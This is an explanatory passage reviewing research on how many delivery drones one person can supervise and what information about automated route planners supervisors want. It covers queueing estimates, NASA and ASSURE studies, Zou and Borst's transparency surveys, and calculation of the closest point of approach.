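Crews sometimes ignored messages that looked like duplicates, and they missed short-lived messages when newer ones covered them. One participant described a standing arrangement to refuse every request for a new plan and accept every request for an overlap. This saved time, but nobody considered whether a particular overlap was safe. If a crew would give the same answer every time, software could give it instead, and the crew could focus on unusual requests.

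Individual messages could also contain too little information. In the city tests, crews had less time to look up missing details, and the researchers often saw them seek a second opinion. Crews were on average less confident in the accuracy of UTM information than in the 2017 tests, even though they rated their situation awareness slightly higher each year. The environment, the software and some of the questions had all changed between the tests, so the cause of the difference cannot be determined from these ratings.

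One site trained people who were not pilots to operate a fleet. They did not always understand notices of two or three words or know how to respond, and they lacked the general aviation procedures that trained pilots could fall back on. This matters because the proposed Part 108 would not require flight coordinators to hold pilot certificates. Wolter and colleagues suggest that training should include accepted procedures for a range of possible events.

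Such procedures did not exist for some common emergencies. After a fault, a drone might land immediately, fly straight home or retrace its outward route, and its crew might or might not file a new plan for the return. Any of these could be reasonable, but a supervisor at another company watching a stray drone approach could not predict which the crew would choose.

Systems also differed in whether they measured height from the ground, from sea level or from a standard mathematical model of the Earth's surface. Where the ground is 40 metres above sea level, a drone 120 metres above the ground is 40 metres higher than one 120 metres above sea level. Mismatches like this led the system to reject plans unexpectedly, and crews usually resolved them by voice, which UTM is supposed to make unnecessary.

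### Alerts that hide other information

In a later NASA simulation, the alerts hindered the operators. Petty and Ghatas, in *Uncrewed Aerial System Traffic Management Beyond Visual Line of Sight*, had ten trained NASA employees each control one drone at a time, in groups of five spread over two control rooms. Each group completed five 40-minute scenarios a day for four days. Two scenarios were routine. The others included an emergency landing, an early return home, or both, involving different drones.

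In one scenario, the drone making an emergency landing left its approved airspace and crossed another drone's route. Software on both aircraft detected the conflict and moved them apart, one by changing height and the other by moving sideways. The participants did not have to steer, but they needed to understand why their aircraft had started to move.

The provider's warning messages appeared where they interfered with the drone's controls, so participants acknowledged them quickly, with little time to read them. A log would record that someone had confirmed the warning, but not whether they knew which drone had strayed. Several participants wanted the display to identify the nonconforming aircraft and give the identification numbers of nearby drones, so that they could contact the right pilot.

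Participants reported low workload throughout. Average mental demand was 3.81 out of 10 in the scenario with two emergencies and 4.08 in the routine scenario with crossing routes, so the hardest scenario received the lowest rating. Practice may explain this, because the scenarios came in the same order every day. Petty and Ghatas describe the results as exploratory. The results also provide little evidence about supervising a fleet, because no participant supervised more than one drone.

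Alert colours caused problems in another study, *Developing and testing two interfaces for Supplemental Data Service Provider (SDSP) tools*. Feldman, Martin and colleagues asked 16 people to find risks in flight plans before takeoff, using two displays. Half specialised in human factors and half had flown drones. Each display covered several drones and showed risks such as a low battery, a nearby building or a crowd under the route.

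On one display, SDSP-CD, clicking a red or yellow alert turned it blue. Participants who then had to count the alerts sometimes left out the one they were looking at. The other display, HATIS, kept the colours, but finding the total took at least six clicks, and users had to remember what they had seen for each drone. For one question about a particular drone's alerts, everyone who used SDSP-CD answered correctly, compared with half of those who used HATIS.

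Yellow also meant different things. On HATIS, a yellow route was acceptable but close to a limit, while on SDSP-CD, a yellow alert meant that the route had exceeded a limit and needed a new plan. The battery limit was 15% on HATIS and 25% on SDSP-CD, so a drone with 20% of its charge left would fall short only on SDSP-CD. A supervisor who moved from a company using HATIS to one using SDSP-CD could therefore accept a flight that the new software had flagged for replanning.

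On a standard usability questionnaire, participants gave SDSP-CD an average of 72.3 out of 100 and HATIS 74.6. Feldman and colleagues treat anything above 69 as good. Participants answered 91% of simple questions correctly with SDSP-CD and 93% with HATIS. One participant who disliked HATIS still answered every simple question correctly with it, so a company should not choose a display on satisfaction ratings alone. The study did not involve live traffic, where a miscounted alert might leave a drone without attention.

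### The fan-out estimate

Robotics researchers use a simple formula, called fan-out, to estimate how many machines one person can handle:

drones per person = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a drone can safely fly without attention, and interaction time is how long the supervisor spends on it each time it needs attention. If a drone can fly alone for 300 seconds and needs 20 seconds of attention, the formula gives 300 ÷ 20 + 1 = 16 drones. While the first drone flies alone, the supervisor can spend 20 seconds on each of the 15 others and get back to the first just as it needs attention again.

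The estimate leaves the supervisor no spare time to look at the whole map, answer a phone call or spend 25 seconds on a difficult case. It also holds only if the drones need attention one after another, at perfectly regular intervals.

Interaction time is also easy to underestimate, because it includes the time a person needs to remember what a drone was doing as well as the time needed to click on a command. *A Cognitive Walkthrough of Multiple Drone Delivery Operations*, by Smith, Sadler and colleagues, cites research showing that people respond more slowly and make more mistakes after they switch tasks, although a cue before the switch may reduce the effect. If remembering what the drone was doing takes another 20 seconds, interaction time doubles to 40 seconds and the formula gives 8.5, so the supervisor can handle eight drones instead of 16.

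For a given set of times, fan-out is best understood as an upper limit on the number of drones one person can supervise. A number below that limit may still be unsafe.

### Why waiting lowers the number

As an illustration, suppose each drone needs attention once every two hours, for three minutes on average. Forty drones would need attention 20 times an hour, which would take up the supervisor's entire hour. The fan-out formula gives the same answer, because each drone flies without attention for 117 minutes at a time and 117 ÷ 3 + 1 = 40.

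Twenty drones would take up only half the supervisor's time, but a request that arrives while the supervisor is busy still has to wait. Requests arrive at irregular intervals, so two drones may need help in the same minute and then none for half an hour. Some cases take 30 seconds and others take ten minutes.

The simplest standard model of this situation is called M/M/1. It assumes that requests arrive at random, that handling times vary widely around their average, and that one person deals with them in order. The average wait before the supervisor starts on a request is:

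average wait = average handling time × u ÷ (1 − u)

Here u is the proportion of the supervisor's time spent on requests. For 20 drones, u is 0.5 and the average wait is 3 × 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 3 minutes. The table shows the model's results for other numbers of drones. Its last column uses two minutes as a benchmark because that is the minimum warning EASA suggests before an airspace closes.

| Drones | Supervisor's time taken up | Average wait | Requests that wait more than two minutes |
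|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 1 minute | 15% |
| 20 | 50% | 3 minutes | 36% |
| 30 | 75% | 9 minutes | 63% |
| 36 | 90% | 27 minutes | 84% |

The average doesn't show how uneven the waits are. With 20 drones, half the requests get attention immediately, while the other half wait six minutes on average. A supervisor might remember a shift as fairly relaxed even though one drone with a failing battery waited much too long.

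If the company decided that no more than 5% of requests should wait longer than two minutes, one person could handle only three or four drones, a tenth of what fan-out allows with the same figures. Shorter or more consistent handling times would help. If every request took exactly three minutes, the average wait with 20 drones would fall from three minutes to one and a half.

The M/M/1 model overstates the longest waits in the table because it assumes that requests arrive at the same rate however many drones are already waiting. A waiting drone does not usually make a second request, so the rate should fall as the queue grows. A sensible supervisor would also take urgent cases first, which shortens the wait for a drone with a failing battery and lengthens it for a routine request.

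The model can also underestimate waiting times because it treats requests as unrelated. An emergency helicopter, a storm or a sudden airspace closure can affect several drones at once. If four drones each need three minutes of attention at the same time, the last one waits nine minutes, even if the supervisor was idle beforehand. For such events, the number of drones in the affected area matters more than the average request rate. A single command that moves all four could be more useful than a lower average workload.

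### Estimates from experts and a computer model

Smith and colleagues used a sudden closure of this kind in a study for NASA. They showed ten experienced pilots and drone operators slides in which one person supervised nine delivery drones over San Diego. In one scenario a battery failed, in another an airspace closure affected four drones, and in the last both happened. Eight of the ten experts thought the combined scenario required immediate action.

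The experts estimated that one person could manage between five and 20 drones, with an average estimate of 13. These were informed guesses, because the experts had only seen the display on slides and had not controlled any of the drones. The researchers also led them through each emergency at a leisurely pace. On a scale from one to seven, the median rating was six both for having enough time and for having a manageable workload, but the researchers attribute these favourable ratings partly to the lack of pressure.

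Experiments in which people controlled several vehicles suggest some caution. According to Smith and colleagues, Porat and colleagues found that people controlling two to four vehicles had difficulty processing information from several sources. In research by Monk and colleagues, supervising several drones at once led to more completed missions but made individual missions less efficient. A delivery company might accept that trade if the only result is late deliveries, but a drone running out of battery would be more serious.

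Evidence for larger fleets comes mostly from models. ASSURE's *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022) describes a project on supervising up to 100 delivery drones. ASSURE, a group of universities that does drone research for the FAA, first reviewed about 100 earlier publications, in which people supervised between two and 20 vehicles. Most of the studies used simulators, few measured safety directly, and none used real drones in missions like those companies now plan.

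ASSURE planned a simulation with human participants but dropped it in 2021 and expanded its computer modelling instead. The model estimates the workload of one simulated supervisor who watches delivery drones between takeoff and landing. The researchers ran it 8,875 times without emergencies and 11,700 times with a lost link, a mid-air collision or an emergency in the airspace.

The number of drones and the number launched at once had the most reliable effects on workload. The lengths of shifts and breaks made no significant difference. Many of the statistically significant effects were small or close to zero, partly because of how the researchers modeled workload. By default, their software added the same workload for every extra drone. They thought this unrealistic for a person scanning a display and replaced it with a logarithmic curve, in which each additional drone adds less than the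 one before. The small effects therefore don't by themselves show that going from 50 drones to 100 hardly matters.

They had reasons for the change, and no good data from real systems to settle the question. But the change means the model cannot be used as independent evidence that one person can supervise 100 drones. ASSURE itself says that experiments with real supervisors and aircraft must verify the results.

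Workload is a poor measure of safety because it can fall during an emergency. A lost link or a collision increased the supervisor's workload, but an emergency in the airspace reduced it overall because the drones had to land and the supervisor had fewer left to watch. A company that judged its staffing by average workload could conclude that the emergency had made the supervisor's job easier.

The model also leaves out several of the situations that would test a supervisor most: two unexpected events at once, a backlog after a distraction, and one event that causes another. In the model, the supervisor finishes dealing with each emergency before returning to the other drones. Real supervisors would probably try to handle the emergency and the other drones at the same time, and might not handle either well.

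ASSURE modelled a second job in which drones have to work together, with some setting controlled fires along a ridge while others watch. The modelled supervisor was often overloaded with only four drones. From their field experience, the researchers thought the model overestimated the workload. Still, applying the number of drones one person can supervise in parcel delivery to drones that depend on each other would be a mistake.

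Industry experts told ASSURE that a delivery drone might have an unexpected event about once a week, and that the drone would usually deal with it alone. If 100 drones each flew 70 hours a week, there would be one event about every 42 minutes. Even if the supervisor had to spend three minutes on every event, the average wait under the M/M/1 model would be about 14 seconds, and fewer than 4% of requests would wait more than two minutes. The standard that allowed only three or four drones in the earlier example would allow 100 here.

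The two examples assume the same handling time and differ only in how often a drone needs attention. ASSURE found no data on that frequency for real delivery services. False alarms and routine messages, such as the negotiations in NASA's city tests, could easily outnumber real emergencies, but the experts' guess of once a week excludes them.

To show that a ratio such as one person to 20 drones meets the proposed Part 108's test of safe management, a company would need its own records of how often people have to act and how long they take. The FAA would also need to know how long each kind of event can safely wait and the most drones one event could affect. The ratio must also specify whether it counts the drones in the air or the drones assigned to the supervisor, because the two numbers can differ. If a company launches one drone every 30 seconds and each flight lasts 20 minutes, 40 are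 in the air at once, regardless of how many are assigned to the supervisor.

### Sharing drones between supervisors

Several experts in the NASA study wanted a colleague who could take over some of their drones if things went badly. Researchers call this arrangement M:N, because a team of M people shares N drones. In the illustrative service above, requests would wait an average of three minutes if two supervisors had 20 drones each, but only one minute if they shared all 40 and each request went to whoever was free. The ratio is still one person to 20 drones, but the wait is shorter because neither supervisor sits idle while the other has a queue.

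ASSURE considered a more specialised version, in which ordinary supervisors keep watching their fleets and pass every unexpected event to a colleague who handles events for a much larger region. In the model, this added little to the ordinary supervisor's workload. But ASSURE did not model the specialist, who might receive several emergencies at once. A company with 5,000 drones, each with one event a week, would have more than 700 events a day.

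The person taking over also has to find out what has already happened. Unlike Bainbridge's plant operators, a colleague who receives a drone with a lost link has had no time to prepare. In the shared service with 40 drones, if the handover added one minute to each request, the average wait would rise from one minute to just over three, which would erase the benefit of sharing. To keep that benefit, the new supervisor's screen would have to show the drone's last known position, its current plan, the cause of the alert and any commands already sent as soon as the drone is handed over.

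## What supervisors say they need to know

A supervisor who takes over a drone with a lost link mainly needs to know what has already happened, but one reviewing a route that the software has just changed has to decide whether the new route is a good one. Some designers start from what the supervisor needs to understand, others from how the algorithm works or what limits the task imposes on everyone.

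### Three ways to explain one detour

Suppose a medical drone flying from a hospital in Rotterdam to one in Delft has to cross the approach to the runway when an airliner is about to land. The software predicts that the two will come too close and sends the drone behind the airliner.

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) presents a model, developed for the US Army, that turns the three parts of a user's situation awareness into three levels of information about an automated system. Level 1 covers the system's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 adds its reasoning and the constraints it took into account. Level 3 covers its predicted outcomes, including the chance of failure. For the medical drone, Level 1 might be "turning left, destination Delft", Level 2 "airliner landing, battery allows a detour", and Level 3 "will pass 1,400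 metres from the airliner and arrive 40 seconds late".

A supervisor does not always need all three levels. Chen and colleagues think that a supervisor who is short of time may manage with the proposed action and its predicted outcome. More information takes longer to read, although software can save the user some work by calculating the outcome. They do not expect transparency always to increase trust, because a good display should make people trust unreliable automation less.

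Explainable AI research starts from the algorithm, often a neural network whose reasoning even its developers struggle to follow. A conventional route planner is easier to explain because it can record its search. For the medical drone, the screen could show a grid laid over the map, the squares the planner evaluated, and the branching routes it tried, each with its flying time. But Zou found that extracting every search tree during the search could slow the planner significantly, and recommends saving only the necessary data and reconstructing the trees afterwards.

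Ecological interface design, which Janisch used for the Rotterdam display, starts from the limits of the task. Suppose the drone is 6 kilometres from Delft and has enough battery to fly 7.5 kilometres. Without wind, it can pass through a given point only if:

distance from drone to point + distance from point to Delft ≤ 7.5 km

The points that meet this condition form an ellipse that extends up to ½ × √(7.5² − 6²) = 2.25 kilometres to either side of the direct route. When the map shows this ellipse, the airliner's protected area and any closed airspace, the supervisor can see the space available to any route, whether a person or the software chooses it.

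These approaches overlap. *Ecological Approach to Increase Agent Transparency in Semi-Automated Air Traffic Control* describes an ecological display for rerouting crewed aircraft, to which the researchers added the constraints that guide a path-planning algorithm. In *Investigating Transparency Needs for Supervising Unmanned Air Traffic Management Systems*, Zou and Borst (2023) object that Chen's model does not explicitly cover how a system makes decisions. This objection is only partly fair, since Level 2 of the model includes reasoning. But "airliner landing" explains only why the drone had to turn, and a supervisor might also want to know why the planner chose left over right.

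### Seven categories and twenty pieces of information

To combine the three approaches, Zou and Borst divided information about a route into seven categories, each of which answers a question:

- Solution: what is the new route?
- Purpose: why does the software propose it?
- Expected outcomes: what will happen if the drone follows it?
- Domain constraints: what limits any possible route?
- Explored solutions: which other routes did the software try?
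- Cost values: how did it score them?
- Computational process: how did it search?

Operational transparency covers the solution, purpose and expected outcomes, while engineering transparency covers explored solutions, cost values and the computational process. Domain constraints fall between the two, because a weak battery limits both the route the drone can fly and the area the planner has to search. This information is presented in order from the result to the inner workings, so a supervisor can stop as soon as the explanation is sufficient.

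Zou and Borst then listed twenty pieces of information, which they call elements. The last column gives invented examples for the medical drone.

| Category | Element | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Solution | 1. Old and new routes | Dashed line straight ahead, solid line behind the airliner |
| Solution | 2. State and planned action at each waypoint | Turn left, with battery for 7 km |
| Purpose | 3. Goals and intentions | Fastest route without a conflict |
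| Expected outcomes, new route | 4. Location of the closest point of approach (CPA) | 2 km from the runway |
| Expected outcomes, new route | 5. Time to CPA | 110 seconds |
| Expected outcomes, new route | 6. Minimum separation | 1,400 metres |
| Expected outcomes, new route | 7. Probability of a loss of separation | 2% |
| Expected outcomes, old route | 8. Location of the loss of separation | On the approach to the runway |
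| Expected outcomes, old route | 9. Start of the loss of separation | In 77 seconds |
| Expected outcomes, old route | 10. Minimum separation | 400 metres |
| Expected outcomes, old route | 11. Probability of a loss of separation | 95% |
| Domain constraints | 12. Required separation | Circle of 1,000 metres around the airliner |
| Domain constraints | 13. Manoeuvring space | Ellipse up to 2.25 km either side of the direct route |
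| Domain constraints | 14. Mission boundary | None here; a narrow corridor for a railway inspection |
| Domain constraints | 15. Wind | 8 metres per second from the west |
| Explored solutions | 16. Search graph | The grid on which the planner works |
| Explored solutions | 17. Explored nodes | Squares it considered as waypoints |
| Explored solutions | 18. Search tree | Branching lines for the routes it tried |
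| Cost values | 19. Cost of each explored route | 440 seconds by way of this square |
| Computational process | 20. Search process | Animation of the tree growing towards Delft |

Cost values and expected outcomes can look alike because both describe a route in numbers. The planner in this research minimises flying time and does not account for uncertainty. It could therefore choose a route that passes 1,010 metres from the airliner over one that passes at 1,400 metres but takes five seconds longer. A supervisor who saw only the cost values would think the closer route was better, and would need the predicted separation to see how little room it leaves for error.

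Zou and Borst found that the displays in MAHALO, ARTIMATION and TAPAS, three European projects on air traffic control, did not show cost values or the computational process. They thought supervisors of a new and highly automated system might still want this information, especially after a failure, and asked potential supervisors whether they would.

### What 24 people wanted from the display

Twelve licensed air traffic controllers and twelve drone operators from Europe and China volunteered for the 2023 survey. The drone group included pilots, engineers and researchers. One person with both backgrounds counted as a controller. Participants read about a centralised rerouting service at Rotterdam and rated, on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "extremely", how useful each element would be for understanding and supervising it. They saw only written descriptions, so that no particular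 design would influence their answers.

The survey described three scenarios. In the simple one, the medical drone receives a route that the supervisor did not expect. In the failure scenario, the planner cannot find any feasible route for the same drone. In the complex scenario, several drones with different missions need to cross the approach to the runway.

Participants saw some value in all twenty elements, but both groups rated operational information above engineering information. One controller wanted to know why the software had chosen a route and what the route's disadvantages were, but saw no use in knowing how the software had found it. A drone operator thought the software's inner workings were something to look at afterwards. Another asked for a very simple table comparing the old and new routes, although participants generally found the predictions for the old route less useful.

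Participants rated wind lowest among the constraints, even though it strongly affects small drones. Zou and Borst suggest that participants could not easily relate wind speed and direction to their task, and that a map of areas too windy for a particular drone might help more.

The survey also asked participants to drag the elements that belonged together into up to six boxes. Zou and Borst counted how often each pair of elements shared a box and used a clustering algorithm to find groups. For both controllers and drone operators, the elements fell into three groups: expected outcomes, the route together with its constraints, and the internal process. Controllers and drone operators differed only over required separation, which controllers placed with the outcomes and drone operators placed with the route and its constraints.

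Zou and Borst see this as support for their taxonomy, but the participants' groups match it only loosely. Participants divided operational information between groups, combined constraints with the route, and put the software's goals with its inner workings, although the taxonomy counts goals as operational. The internal process does form a recognisable group, which supports keeping it on a separate display layer. A designer who followed the participants' groups would also put the battery limit on the same layer as the route.

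### The extended study has the same participants

*Towards a unified taxonomy for algorithmic transparency* (Zou and Borst, 2026) extended this work with pictures of the proposed display. Like the 2023 article, it reports on 12 controllers and 12 drone experts from Europe and China, including one person with both backgrounds. Its test of controllers' written ratings across scenarios gives the same value as in 2023, to three decimal places. Zou's dissertation reproduces a single questionnaire in which the pictures come after the written descriptions. The two articles therefore almost certainly describe the same people, and their matching findings on the written ratings should count as one result.

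The extended article improves on the statistics in the 2023 paper. Both use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between paired ratings by size and adds up the ranks that favour one side. With 12 people, the ranks can add up to no more than 78 (1 + 2 + … + 12), but the 2023 paper gives totals of 544 for controllers and 493.5 for drone operators, so it must have counted each person's ratings in the three scenarios as separate cases. Since one person's ratings tend to resemble each other, this makes the result look more certain than it is.

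The extended article averages each person's ratings and reports a rank total of 74 out of 78 for controllers (p < 0.01). The remaining ranks add up to four, so at most two controllers can have rated engineering information higher than operational information. The drone experts' result is similar. The preference for operational information is therefore strong within this sample, despite the problem with the first analysis.

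### Why failures and heavy traffic changed the answers

Engineering information seemed more useful when the planner failed. In normal operation, a supervisor can judge a proposed route by its outcomes without knowing how the software found it. After a failure, there is no route to judge, and the supervisor has to find out what went wrong.

Zou and Borst suggest how a supervisor might do this. The predicted conflict on the old route explains why the drone had to move. The constraints may then show that a weak battery or a strong headwind has left it without a usable route. If a route still seems possible, the problem may be in the search itself. Suppose a gap 600 metres wide remains between two closed areas, but the planner works with squares one kilometre wide. It may treat every square in the gap as blocked and report that no route exists. A supervisor who can see the grid might spot the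 gap and send the drone through it. The message "no route found" would not reveal the gap, because it would look the same if the drone were really trapped.

Respondents valued engineering information less in heavy traffic. According to the questionnaire, all the elements would be available for every drone, or 120 elements for six drones. Several search trees would also be hard to tell apart on one map. One respondent wrote that "it is more important to only look at the conclusive information".

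The statistical support for these changes is limited. Controllers rated engineering information significantly lower in the complex scenario than in the failure scenario (p = 0.009), but they did not rate it significantly higher in the failure scenario than in the simple one. The drone operators' written ratings did not differ significantly between conditions.

The wording of the questions may also have influenced the answers. In the questionnaire in Zou's dissertation, participants in the failure scenario had to choose what they would need "to understand why the system fails", which invites interest in how the system works internally. The wording for the complex scenario mentioned "information overload" and the possibility that there might not be time to check everything. Participants who then asked for less information may have been repeating a concern they had just read.

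The averages for operational and engineering information also both include the domain constraints, which makes them harder to interpret. When participants explained what would help after a failure, several mentioned the drone's physical limits, its manoeuvring space or its mission boundary, so some of the apparent demand for engineering information may have been demand for constraints. The failure scenario also left out five elements that depend on having a new route, so its operational average does not cover the same information as the averages for the other scenarios. Separate averages for the constraints and a neutral question would make the pattern easier to trust.

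If the pattern is real, it creates a problem for designers, because supervisors want less on the screen in heavy traffic, when there are more conflicts and they may need more help. Participants wanted access to almost everything during a failure near the runway, even though that is also urgent. Zou and Borst recommend making information available on demand and training supervisors to find what is relevant quickly. The order suggested for diagnosing a failure could be part of that training, since it lets a supervisor stop at the battery limit without opening the search tree.

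### Fourteen pictures

For the second part of the questionnaire, Zou and Borst turned the 20 elements into 14 pictures, or visual prototypes. They combined the four predictions for the old route in one picture and the four for the new route in another. A red area marked the predicted loss of separation, and amber crosses marked the closest points of approach on the new route. Other pictures showed the drone's manoeuvring space, the squares the planner had explored and an animation of its search.

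Participants' preferences stayed broadly the same when they rated the pictures in the simple and complex scenarios, so the written descriptions had probably given them a reasonable idea of what to expect. But controllers now found the information somewhat less useful in the simple scenario and more useful in the complex one, while drone experts found it less useful in both. Zou and Borst suspect that participants disliked visual clutter and that controllers, who are used to radar displays, could better imagine how the pictures would fit together on one screen.

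When shown pictures, the drone experts also rated engineering information significantly below operational information in the complex scenario (p = 0.027), a difference that had not appeared with the written descriptions. A search tree that sounds helpful in writing may seem much less so when it covers the map. The controllers' ratings also differed overall (p = 0.028), but not significantly between any two conditions.

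The search tree had seemed most useful after a failure, but this part of the questionnaire left out the failure scenario to save time. The study therefore does not show whether people would still want the tree in that situation once they had seen what it looked like.

### Probability or distance

Drone experts liked the figure for the probability of a loss of separation, which they could use to judge how confident the software was in its route. One controller objected that "ATC does not control considering probability". Another said that probability might not represent the danger well, and that if the separation was too small, the priority would be to increase it. Controllers paid more attention to where the aircraft would come closest and how far apart they would be at that point.

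Their work may explain the difference. A controller has to keep aircraft a fixed minimum distance apart and acts when the predicted distance falls below that minimum. Someone who develops or flies drones knows that wind and navigation errors can make the prediction wrong.

Neither the probability of a breach nor the predicted separation is enough on its own to judge how dangerous a conflict is. Two conflicts may both have a 20% chance of breaching a 1,000-metre minimum, but a breach would probably leave the aircraft 950 metres apart in one and only 100 metres apart in the other. A predicted separation of 1,100 metres can be less reliable in gusty weather than in calm weather. If the prediction errors follow a normal distribution, the chance of a breach is about 2% with a standard deviation of 50 metres and about 37% with a standard deviation of 300 metres.

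A display could give the predicted distance with its likely range, such as "1,100 metres, probably between 800 and 1,400". Controllers would get the distance they look for, and drone experts would see how uncertain it is. The survey did not test this format. Zou and Borst argue that the planner should normally keep the probability close to zero and explain why when it cannot, for example because a change in the wind has altered the drone's flight time.

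### Could one display suit both groups?

The 2023 survey found no significant difference in transparency needs between controllers and drone operators. Zou and Borst took this to suggest that a "one-size-fits-all" solution would be possible. That may be true, but the test is weak evidence for it.

With only 12 people in each group, the survey could easily miss a real difference. If the true difference were half a standard deviation, conventionally a medium effect, the survey would detect it only about one time in five. The difference would have to be about 1.2 standard deviations for the survey to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If ratings within each group had a standard deviation of one point, that would be 1.2 points on the five-point scale, more than the step from "moderately useful" to "very useful".

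Showing that the groups are similar requires an equivalence test. The researchers first decide how large a difference would matter to a designer, say half a point, and then check whether the data rule out anything larger. With 12 people in each group and the same one-point standard deviation, the usual 90% confidence interval would extend about 0.7 points either side of the observed difference, so the survey could not rule out a half-point difference even if the two observed averages were identical. If the groups really had the same average, the test would need about 70 people in each group to have an 80% chance of showing that they differ by less than half a point.

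Averages can also hide disagreement within a group. Controllers tended to use the ends of the scale, while drone experts stayed closer to the middle. If one controller rates an element "not at all useful" and another rates it "extremely useful", they have the same average as two drone experts who both choose "moderately useful". A display that always showed the element would annoy the first controller, but leaving it out would deprive the second of useful information.

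There is still a good argument for giving both groups the same information. Zou points out that everyone in the survey had to imagine working as a UTM supervisor. A drone about to cross an airliner's path poses the same problem for a former controller as for a former drone pilot. The nearly identical groupings of the elements also suggest that the two groups thought about the information similarly.

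The two groups differed more over how to call up the information. Controllers generally preferred to click on an aircraft or hover over it, as they do on a radar screen. Drone experts tended to prefer a button for the whole map or automatic activation. More than a quarter of the controllers (at least four of the 12) never wanted to see the algorithm's inner workings, while drone experts preferred to keep the option. One system could accommodate these preferences with a common set of information and adjustable settings, though this would be less uniform than one display for everyone. The extended article concludes that transparency needs depend on both the situation and the operator's background.

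These ratings don't show what people would use at work. More than half of the participants thought transparency would not add much to their workload, but none had tried to read a search tree while controlling moving drones, and choosing the wrong information had no consequences. Zou acknowledges that the answers may not reflect what people actually need, and later reduced the display to eight buttons to find out which ones supervisors would press in live simulated traffic.

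## What supervisors use during live traffic

Sixteen people tried Zou's eight-button display in a working simulator. Each button switched one kind of information on or off, and Zou recorded which buttons the participants used while the traffic moved. They relied most on predictions of how close a drone would come to a crewed aircraft. When the route planner failed, many also looked at the routes it had explored, but hardly anyone replayed the planner's search step by step.

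### Calculating the closest point of approach

It is hard to judge by eye how close two aircraft will come when one is much faster than the other. Suppose an airliner is flying east at 70 metres per second. A drone 7,000 metres east and 2,800 metres south of it is flying north at 20 metres per second. The drone will cross the airliner's track in 140 seconds. By then the airliner will be 2,800 metres past the crossing point, so the drone seems to pass safely behind it.

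The calculation starts with the drone's position and velocity relative to the airliner. With the eastward part first and the northward part second, these are:

Δp = (7,000, −2,800) metres

Δv = (0 − 70, 20 − 0) = (−70, 20) metres per second

After t seconds, the drone's relative position is Δp + Δv × t, and the square of the distance between the two aircraft is:

d² = |Δp|² + 2t(Δp · Δv) + t²|Δv|²

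The dot means multiplying the two eastward parts, multiplying the two northward parts and adding the results. Plotted against time, d² is a U-shaped curve. Its lowest point is where the slope, 2(Δp · Δv) + 2t|Δv|², equals zero, which gives the time to the closest point of approach (CPA):

time to CPA = −(Δp · Δv) ÷ |Δv|²

Here, Δp · Δv is 7,000 × (−70) + (−2,800) × 20 = −546,000, and |Δv|² is 70² + 20² = 5,300. The time to CPA is therefore 546,000 ÷ 5,300, or about 103 seconds. At that moment, the drone is about 211 metres west and 740 metres south of the airliner, so they are √(211² + 740²), or about 769 metres, apart. This is below the 1 km minimum in Zou's experiment. They are less than 1 km apart for about 18 seconds, beginning 94 seconds from now.

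A small change in the wind can determine whether there is a conflict. If a headwind slowed the drone to 15 metres per second, the closest distance would be about 1,270 metres and there would be no conflict. Software therefore has to repeat the calculation as new data arrive. *DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone* (2026) describes a prediction that works this way, though for collision avoidance by the drone itself.

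The formula also assumes that both aircraft keep their current speed and direction. If one is about to turn, the formula can miss a conflict or predict one that will never happen. *Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms* (2025) suggests checking intended velocities as well as current ones. When routes contain turns, software can divide them into straight segments, line up the segments' start times and apply the formula to each pair of segments. *Solution space path planning* (2026) does this for crewed aircraft. Zou's display likewise predicted the closest point along the drone's planned route, so a supervisor could see a conflict beyond the next turn.

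### Eight buttons on the map

The first three buttons in the table belong to operational transparency, the next three to domain transparency and the last two to engineering transparency.

| Button | What appears on the map | Details after a right-click |
|---|---|---|
| Waypoint state | Green dots at the waypoints of the drone's route | Remaining battery, arrival time and change of heading |
| CPA on the flying route | A cross where the drone, on its current route, will be closest to a crewed aircraft | Distance, time and sources of uncertainty |
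| CPA on the direct route | The same prediction if the drone flew straight to its destination | The same |
| Geofence grid | The squares that the supervisor can close to drones | None |
| Wind field | Moving particles and coloured arrows, with red for strong wind | Wind speed and direction at one place |
| Manoeuvring space | The area within which the drone can deviate and still reach its destination | None |
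| Explored space | The points and branches that the planner tried | The cost of a route through one point, compared with the best route |
| Search process | The planner's search in stages, with a slider to move back and forth | None |

A CPA cross is orange if the predicted distance is at least 1 km and red if it is less. The details include how much the wind near the drone varies and how uncertain the crewed aircraft's path is, rated "low" for emergency helicopters and aircraft on instrument routes and "medium" for aircraft flying visually. Supervisors have to combine these facts themselves to judge how far off the predicted distance could be. The display doesn't show, for example, that a predicted 1,100 metres might turn out to be 800.

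Some information was always visible, including a circle with a 1 km radius around each crewed aircraft. Messages in the bottom left corner announced new traffic, changes of route and planner failures, and disappeared after about 35 seconds. Drones under automatic control were blue and turned a darker blue when the software rerouted them.

Participants could intervene by closing squares of airspace or taking over a single drone, which then turned green. They could command the drone to fly a particular heading, go straight to its destination or land immediately. A green drone ignored geofences, and the participant was responsible for its safety until handing it back to the UTM system.

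### Two planners that leave different clues

Participants worked with two route planners in turn. Both had to avoid closed squares and moving aircraft, but they searched differently and produced different pictures on the screen.

Zeta*-SIPP is a graph-based planner. It first checks the direct route. If that is blocked, it tries progressively longer routes, searching an ellipse that grows outwards from the direct line. It stops at the first route without a conflict, which is the fastest its grid allows because it has already ruled out all the faster ones. The planner can join any two points on the grid with a straight line, so drones do not have to zigzag from square to square.

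"SIPP" stands for safe interval path planning. For each point on the grid, the planner stores the periods when no aircraft is in the way, for example "free until 60 seconds from now, and again after 95 seconds". This takes much less computing than storing a separate entry for every second. *Optimal any-angle path planning in static and dynamic environments* (Zou and Borst, 2026) reports that Zeta*-SIPP is more than ten times as fast as the leading earlier planner that guarantees the fastest route. The slower planner in the Valencia simulation showed that speed matters to supervisors too.

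Informed RRT* is a sampling-based planner. It picks a random point on the map, extends the nearest branch of its tree a limited distance towards that point, and keeps the new branch only if nothing blocks it. If going through the end of the new branch shortens the route to nearby points in the tree, the planner reconnects them through it. It has a usable route as soon as one branch reaches the destination.

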